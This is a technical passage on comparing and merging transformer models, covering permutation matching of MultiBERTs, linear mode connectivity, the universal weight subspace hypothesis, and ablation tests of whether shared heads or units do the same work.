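Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, tried it on five of the MultiBERTs:

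1. Run the same sentences through both models and record the activity of every unit.
2. Correlate each unit in one model with each unit in the same layer of the other.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.
4. Reorder the second model's units to follow this pairing, and reorder the next layer's incoming weights to compensate.
5. For attention, first find the best pairing of units for every possible pair of heads, then use these results to pair the heads.

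Matching both feed-forward units and heads before mixing the models gave a barrier of 3.71, compared with 4.31 when only the feed-forward units were matched. This is still very high. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 3.71 means the merged model gives the correct hidden word a probability about 41 times lower on average. The matched units had an average correlation of at most 0.3. After fine-tuning, matching lowered the barrier on six of eight GLUE tasks but raised it on MNLI and QNLI.

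Verma and Elbayad considered only reorderings, so this doesn't show that the MultiBERTs use different mechanisms. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also allowed rotations and other changes, and found paths with low or no barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models. Li and Shen transformed both models instead of only one, and found barriers close to zero for language models with 160 million parameters and small barriers for models with billions. A barrier may therefore only mean that the search left out the right transformation.

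The success of these newer methods also needs careful interpretation. They choose the transformation by minimising the loss of the merged models, much as task-loss matching trains a stitching connector. Unlike a connector, an exact transformation of this kind can't add abilities to either model, because it leaves both models' outputs unchanged. But a merged model can perform well without matched units. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes findings that very wide networks connect without any alignment, because the merged network acts increasingly like an ensemble, a combination of separate models. Such a path could join two networks that compute their outputs through different steps.

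### Do many models' weights lie in one subspace?

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that networks with the same design tend to converge on the same few directions in weight space, largely regardless of their starting weights or training data. For each layer, they collect the weight matrices of many models, subtract the mean and find the principal components. They then rebuild each model from the strongest components, using coefficients specific to that model.

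The rebuilt models often work well. With 16 directions from about 500 image Transformers, rebuilt versions of models in the collection scored 94.1%, compared with 94.4% for the originals. Rebuilt versions of five new models scored 87.8%, compared with 91.3%. For RoBERTa, the directions came from adapters (small trainable additions to frozen weights) for other GLUE tasks, and only the coefficients were trained for a new task. The average score was 84.0, compared with 83.7 for ordinary adapters.

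Much of this evidence concerns models with a common origin. The Mistral adapters all modify one base model, and the LLaMA and Flan-T5 collections consist of fine-tuned models. Many of the 177 GPT-2 models belong to one developer's series for different software projects. Subtracting the mean removes most of what such models inherited, but the remaining differences may occupy few directions because fine-tuning began from the same starting point. Fifty Mistral adapters were too few to find all of these directions. On new tasks, directions from 50 adapters gave a score of 55.8, compared with 72.3 for directions from 450 adapters and 73.7 for the original adapters.

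Networks trained from scratch provide the best test of the hypothesis. For nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, rebuilding the networks from the common directions lowered average accuracy on new tasks from 81.0% to 77.9%. This is a notable result for so few models, but the method does not match units across networks. Pooling the columns of a weight matrix makes their order irrelevant, but the order of the entries within each column still matters, and in a hidden layer that order is arbitrary. A useful check would be to reorder each network's hidden units at random, with compensating changes in the next layer, and repeat the analysis. If the common directions disappeared, they would depend on how the units are numbered, not on what the networks compute.

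Kaushik and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, enough models would reveal a common subspace, but they say this doesn't prove that one exists in real networks. Even a confirmed subspace wouldn't show a common mechanism, because models can perform different tasks by using different coefficients on the same directions, as the 500 image Transformers do. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what the directions do.

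### Testing whether a common part does the same work

Disabling the part in question and comparing the effects is a more informative test. Suppose a multilingual encoder classifies the sentiment of 90% of reviews correctly in both English and French. Disabling 20 attention heads lowers accuracy to 65% in English and 89% in French, while disabling 20 random heads lowers it by one point in either language. Both languages use the same weights, but only English sentiment classification depends much on those heads. If accuracy fell to 65% in both languages, the next step would be to check whether the errors occurred on translations of the same reviews.

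| Situation | What to disable | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint | The same heads or units in each model | Changes on the same texts, including HANS-type cases |
| One encoder for several languages | The same heads or units during each language's texts | Changes on translations of the same texts |
| Independently trained encoders | Matched heads or units, with the matching done on other texts | Changes for matched parts and for randomly paired ones |

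When disabling part of a model, replacing its activity with the average, as Prakash and colleagues did, is usually better than setting it to zero, which can give later layers inputs they never normally receive. A small effect doesn't prove that the part is unused, because other parts may compensate for its loss. If disabling a part has similar effects in both models, an interchange intervention can test whether it also carries the same information in both.
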